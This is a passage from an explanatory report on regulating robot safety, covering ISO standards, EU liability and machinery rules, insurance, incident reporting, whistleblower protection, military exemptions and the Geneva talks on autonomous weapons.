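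The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 specifies how reliable individual safety functions must be, whereas the 2011 edition set one general level for most of them. It also covers cybersecurity, since an intruder who can change a robot's settings can disable its stop function. But its table of limits for contact with people is only advisory.

Companies that sell robots and robot parts write much of the text of robot standards. Novanta, a supplier of robot components, describes taking part in the ISO working group on balancing robots, where manufacturers, safety engineers and technical experts debate the draft line by line. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that the company helped draft the humanoid standards that the Chinese government approved in 2026. These companies know the hazards better than almost anyone. But a company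 can also argue for a limit that its own product already meets, and pedestrians and warehouse pickers are much less likely to have an engineer representing them at the meeting.

Industry influence hasn't made every standard lenient. Three-quarters of the German integrators in an earlier survey complained that safety standards held back their collaborative robots. Industry may have more influence on what a standard leaves out and how long it takes to write.

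Humanoids still have no finished international safety standard of their own. The proposal for one, published by BSI, Britain's standards body, noted that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around, and that balancing robots were already working in industry. Drafting began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable. In mid-2026 ISO still listed the standard, ISO 25785-1, as a committee draft, an early stage at which national bodies comment.

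Even when it is finished, the standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It will not cover homes, hospitals, the armed forces or robots whose travel is entirely controlled by a remote operator. ISO plans a separate part for companies that install the robots. Researchers have been slow to fill the gap. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most were about physical safety and fewer dealt with standards or cybersecurity. A company that sells a humanoid to families in 2027 will therefore have to rely on older standards for personal-care robots and on its own judgement.

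### Making firms pay for the harm

The maker in the earlier example left out a $400 safeguard because it expected to pay for only 30 per cent of the harm. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) should raise that share. It covers products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026.

Liability under the directive is "no-fault". An injured person doesn't have to show that the maker was careless, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Chambers, a legal publisher, notes that even this has been hard in practice, because makers know far more about their products than the people who get hurt. The directive helps claimants in several ways:

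- A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- If the case is so technical that proof is excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

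The maker can rebut each presumption with evidence. The second links liability to the Machinery Regulation. If a robot's controls let an operator choose a dangerous setting, that breach of the Regulation would help an injured person win their case.

The EU's reformed Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, whether a company sells it separately or builds it into a machine. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024), a chart from the privacy association IAPP, also lists online software services and AI systems as products. A maker remains liable for defects that its later updates introduce. This matters for robots because a company can raise a stopping threshold on thousands of machines overnight, long after selling them.

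On the earlier figures, the safeguard reduces expected harm by $800. If the new rules raised the maker's expected share of that harm from 30 to 55 per cent, the safeguard would save the maker $440, more than its $400 price. Nobody yet knows how far the share will rise, since no court has applied the directive.

The directive mainly targets makers, so a warehouse that tapes over a robot's safety scanner would usually face claims under national negligence law instead. The Commission proposed a companion law to make fault-based claims about AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025. The directive also doesn't require makers to carry insurance, so a start-up with few assets still can't pay large damages.

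Evidence that product liability improves safety is mixed. In 1994 the US Congress ended manufacturers' liability for most small aircraft over 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in 2012 that aircraft had fewer accidents after passing that age, apparently because pilots and owners who could no longer sue became more careful. Holding robot makers liable could likewise make owners less careful, which matters most where owners control much of the risk. But manufacturers had designed those aircraft long before, so the study couldn't show whether the threat of lawsuits leads to safer designs, the main purpose of liability.

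### When compulsory insurance helps

A law requiring robot companies to insure against injuries would deal with the problem of firms too poor to pay for the injuries they cause. It could also reduce injuries if insurers charged careful firms less. Without insurance, the company with one robot and $1 million in assets would not buy the $400 safeguard, because it could never lose the full $5 million. If the law made it insure for the whole amount, a fair premium, ignoring overheads, would be $1,000 without the safeguard and $200 with it. The company would then save $800 on its premium by spending $400 on the safeguard, provided the insurer could check that the safeguard was there.

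Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm overall only when insurers' efforts to reduce risk outweigh moral hazard, the tendency of insured firms to be less careful because somebody else will pay. Insurers reduce risk by inspecting customers, charging risky ones more, leaving them to pay part of each loss, refusing cover and funding safety research. These efforts have the most potential where firms were already taking too little care, for example because they couldn't pay the damages they might owe, were racing for market share or were overconfident.

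Trout concludes that insurance has the most potential to help with catastrophes that hurt outsiders. It has much less for small risks and for accidents that hurt a firm's own customers, because buyers already punish unsafe products. Trout proposes requiring developers of advanced AI to insure against catastrophic risks only, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own together. A developer could not meet this requirement with a "pure captive", an insurer that it owns and that covers nobody else. Trout works for a company in the business of insuring AI, though the company did not fund the research.

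Most robot accidents are the kind where Trout expects less from insurance. A robot that breaks a worker's arm causes a small loss by an insurer's standards, and the warehouse that bought the robot has some reason to complain. Trout's argument for insurance applies better to a delivery robot that hits a pedestrian, and best to a faulty update sent to thousands of home humanoids.

An older form of compulsory insurance suggests that this approach can reduce ordinary injuries too. American employers must generally insure their workers against injury, and among larger firms, those with worse safety records pay higher premiums. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated in 1989 that workplace death rates would be more than 20 per cent higher without this system. Insurers have decades of claims data for workplace injuries but almost none for humanoids. Trout also acknowledges that critics have documented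 insurers who underpriced risks to win customers or accepted box-ticking in place of safety.

### Making a weakening visible

Liability and reputation do little to restrain a firm if nobody learns that it has loosened a safety setting. Publicity can have a large effect. From 2009, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued press releases about workplaces whose fines passed a certain amount. In a 2020 study, Matthew Johnson compared cases just above and below that amount and found that one press release improved compliance at other workplaces as much as 210 extra inspections would have. Those workplaces also had fewer injuries.

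American regulators already get more information about automated cars than about any other robot. NHTSA collects crash reports and can demand companies' internal records. A company that discovers a safety defect has five working days to tell the agency, and NHTSA can order a recall if the company won't start one. These powers cover software too, as when Tesla had to disable its rolling stops. But American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so NHTSA usually acts only after a car is on the road.

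In June 2025 NHTSA relaxed the reporting rules, giving companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. Companies no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a vehicle was towed, and they have to report a minor crash by a driverless car only if it causes at least $1,000 of damage. The changes reduce paperwork for minor crashes, and companies must still report crashes that kill people or send them to hospital. But minor crashes are common enough to reveal a change in a car's behaviour early, so having fewer reports of them makes such changes harder to spot. Researchers also can no longer directly compare the totals from before and after June 2025. Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold their descriptions of a crash as confidential business information.

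Factory and warehouse robots have no similar system. American employers must report amputations and hospital admissions to OSHA, whatever caused them. Nathan Sanders and colleagues searched the reports from 2015 to 2022 and found 77 accidents involving robots. The reports don't give the hours each type of robot had worked, so nobody can use them to work out whether a model with more accidents is more dangerous or just more widely used.

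A recorder inside the robot would help investigators with individual accidents. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued in 2017 that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, to store what the robot sensed and decided. The Machinery Regulation requires some similar recording. Machines must collect evidence of changes to their software or settings, and makers must enable a log of safety software versions that goes back five years. Self-evolving machines must also record data about their safety decisions and keep it for one year.

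An inspector could use such a log to see that a firm had raised a threshold in March and that injuries began in April. But the regulation grants access to these safety logs only to national authorities that make a reasoned request. Injured people usually have three years to bring a claim under the liability directive, but the record of the robot's decision may be gone before they sue. Buyers can secure stronger rights by contract. A warehouse could insist on access to the logs, advance notice of any change to safety software, and the right to refuse an update. Its insurer could ask for the same logs, which would show whether anyone was still testing the scanner.

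Employees often know about a weakened rule before outsiders do. In the United States, their protection depends heavily on the industry and the state. Under the main federal workplace law, a worker who suffers retaliation for a safety complaint has only 30 days to report it to OSHA and can't sue personally. California, where Figure AI is based, lets employees sue. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive covers product safety and makes the employer prove that a dismissal wasn't retaliation.

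Since 2015, American law has also allowed NHTSA to pay car industry whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects if these exceed $1 million. In 2021 the agency paid more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer who had reported engine defects. No equivalent programme covers factory robots or humanoids.

Rewards seem to encourage employees to report wrongdoing. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found in 2010 that employees exposed 41 per cent of large American corporate frauds in health care, where informants can claim a share of the money recovered, and 14 per cent of those elsewhere. Safety may differ from fraud, because colleagues may honestly disagree with an engineer who thinks a robot is too dangerous. A reward would also not have helped a Figure engineer unless the company had broken a rule that carries a large penalty, and few such rules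 apply to humanoids.

### Who is responsible for a robot?

Asimov wrote his laws for robots to follow, but most people who have since written rules for real robots have addressed them to humans. In 2010, two British councils that fund research in science and the humanities convened a group that wrote five principles of robotics. Under these principles, robots are tools and humans are responsible for them, so people should always be able to find out who is legally responsible for a robot.

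The first principle is that nobody should design robots solely or primarily to kill or harm humans, "except in the interests of national ...". The group accepted that this would limit what companies could sell, but thought the public would not otherwise regard robots as safe. The makers who pledged in 2022 not to arm their robots had much the same reason. The exception allows sales to the customer with the strongest interest in armed robots, the state, which also decides what national security requires. The government in "Little Lost Robot" could have used the exception to justify the shortened First Law.

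Robin Murphy and David Woods proposed three replacement laws in *Beyond Asimov* in 2009:

1. A human may not deploy a robot unless the whole system of people and machines meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
2. A robot must respond to humans as appropriate for their roles.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can hand over control smoothly and this doesn't conflict with the other two laws.

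The first law puts the duty on whoever deploys the robot. Uber would have broken it in Arizona even if every part of the car had worked as designed, because the system included a lone, unsupervised operator. The car also failed to provide the smooth handover that the third law requires, since its alarm sounded a fifth of a second before the impact.

Neither set of principles has legal force. The first of Murphy and Woods's laws also depends on the quality of existing standards, so a company that deploys a humanoid today could meet the highest professional standard available even though that standard is not very high. The idea of responsibility behind both sets has held up better, and the new European laws follow it by placing every duty on a company or a person.

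### Military exceptions in civil law

The AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by armies or private contractors. The Act does apply if someone later uses such a system for another purpose, such as policing, or if a company sells a system for both civilian and military use.

The Machinery Regulation uses a different test, based on a machine's design rather than its use. It excludes weapons and machines "specially designed and constructed for military or police purposes". A humanoid built for both warehouses and armies would still have to meet the regulation, which gives some protection against military settings ending up in civilian robots. A company could avoid the regulation by developing a separate military model, and that might be safer for warehouse workers anyway.

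Supporters of these exceptions have a strong legal argument, because the EU's treaties leave national security to its member states. Lawmakers also reasoned that international law is a better framework for military AI. A rule that a machine must never create a hazardous situation also makes little sense for a missile, which is designed to cause harm.

Critics, including many civil liberties groups, object that governments can stretch "national security" to cover surveillance and border control. The exception also leaves a safety gap, because the law of war restricts whom an army may attack but does much less to ensure that a robot carrying crates in an army depot will stop for a soldier in front of it. That robot poses the same danger as a cart in a civilian warehouse. A narrower exception could exempt weapons from the civil rules but still apply those rules to military machines that only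 move, lift or carry. Armies might reply that they have their own safety rules and that the same robot may need to work under fire, where stopping for every obstacle could get people killed.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

If civil law leaves weapons out, only national policy and treaties can regulate them. The main international forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. On 21 November 2026, after more than ten years of discussion, its members agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. A group of government experts has 2027 and 2028 to write the text. The members left open whether the text will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

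Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had led the push for a binding protocol, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating it. In October the Peruvian diplomat chairing part of the talks had proposed negotiations towards a "draft protocol" by 2028, with 15 days of meetings a year (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. Under the consensus rule, either country could block a treaty mandate.

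Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the result a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted that members had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty.

The substance is also unsettled. ThePrint reported that a draft discussed earlier in the year called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". This wording is as flexible as the "appropriate levels" of judgement in American policy. The ICRC (2026) proposed firmer rules, which would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly and limit the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature. They could attack a tank, for example, but not an apartment block that soldiers were using. Under these rules, the software would not have to tell a fighter from a civilian, which is its hardest problem.

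Supporters of a treaty have a way around the consensus rule. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign coalition, points out that any member can propose a protocol, and that if a majority of at least 65 members agree, a negotiating conference must follow. This route might produce a stronger text, but probably without the United States or Russia. The countries that joined would then be like the careful company in Gan's model, whose rivals hardly slow down.

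Compliance would be hard to check however the rules were worded. An inspector can count missiles, but a software update could allow a drone that needed an operator's approval one day to choose its own targets the next.

### Would heavier rules do more harm than good?

Critics say that strict rules delay useful machines, protect large companies and drive innovation abroad. Delaying a machine that is safer than what it replaces can lead to avoidable deaths, an argument also made for releasing self-driving cars early. This objection is serious for robots that take over dangerous factory work.

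However, some of the delay comes from unfinished rules rather than strict ones. In a 2017 study of American medical device approvals, Ariel Dora Stern found that the first device of its kind waited about seven months, or 34 per cent, longer than the next. The novelty of the technology explained little of this, but approval became considerably faster once the regulator published clear guidelines. Similarly, according to the EU's July 2026 amendment to its AI rules, late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected. A finished humanoid standard might therefore speed up sales as well as prevent injuries.

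Liability can also discourage innovation. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that when American suppliers of plastics for medical implants faced a surge of lawsuits, innovation in implants fell sharply. But Viscusi and Moore found in 1993 that moderate liability costs were associated with more new products, and only very high costs with fewer. The effect seems to depend on how high the costs are, so it is not a general reason to exempt robot makers from liability.

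Small firms have better grounds for complaint. If outside testing costs $300,000 for each model of robot, a maker that sells 10,000 pays $30 per robot, while one that sells 200 pays $1,500. Small and medium-sized firms make up 98 per cent of Europe's machinery sector, according to iTeh, a standards publisher. Stern also found that small firms were less likely to be the first to sell a new kind of device, which fits the idea that they can't afford the wait. The regulation encourages testing bodies to charge small firms less, which would help. Exempting small firms from the safety requirements would be riskier, because struggling start-ups already have the least reason to be careful.

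Companies sometimes move to avoid rules. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving cars because Uber had refused to get a testing permit. Uber took the cars to Arizona, where the governor welcomed them and the state required no such permit. Fifteen months later, one of Uber's self-driving cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg there. Nobody knows whether a California permit would have prevented a similar crash, but the move shows how easily a state can lose control over testing.

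Rules on sales are harder to avoid by relocating. A manufacturer that leaves Europe must still meet the Machinery Regulation to sell robots there, so moving a factory or laboratory gains it little unless it also stops selling in Europe.

China, the destination critics usually have in mind, is also writing rules. In August 2026 its industry ministry proposed at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, including some on safety and ethics, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The ministry is also pushing for the capacity to deploy humanoids by the ten thousand. The plan weakens the claim that Europe's main competitor will have no rules, but it doesn't prove that Chinese robots will be as safe as European law requires. Many of the planned standards are about terms, interfaces and performance, and a standard can be lenient.

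The objection is strongest for armed forces. Several European countries bordering Russia have recently left the treaty that bans landmines because they decided they might need mines to defend themselves. They had honoured it for years while they felt safe. A ban on autonomous weapons could fail in the same way, and faster, since a country that already owned drones might only need to change their software.
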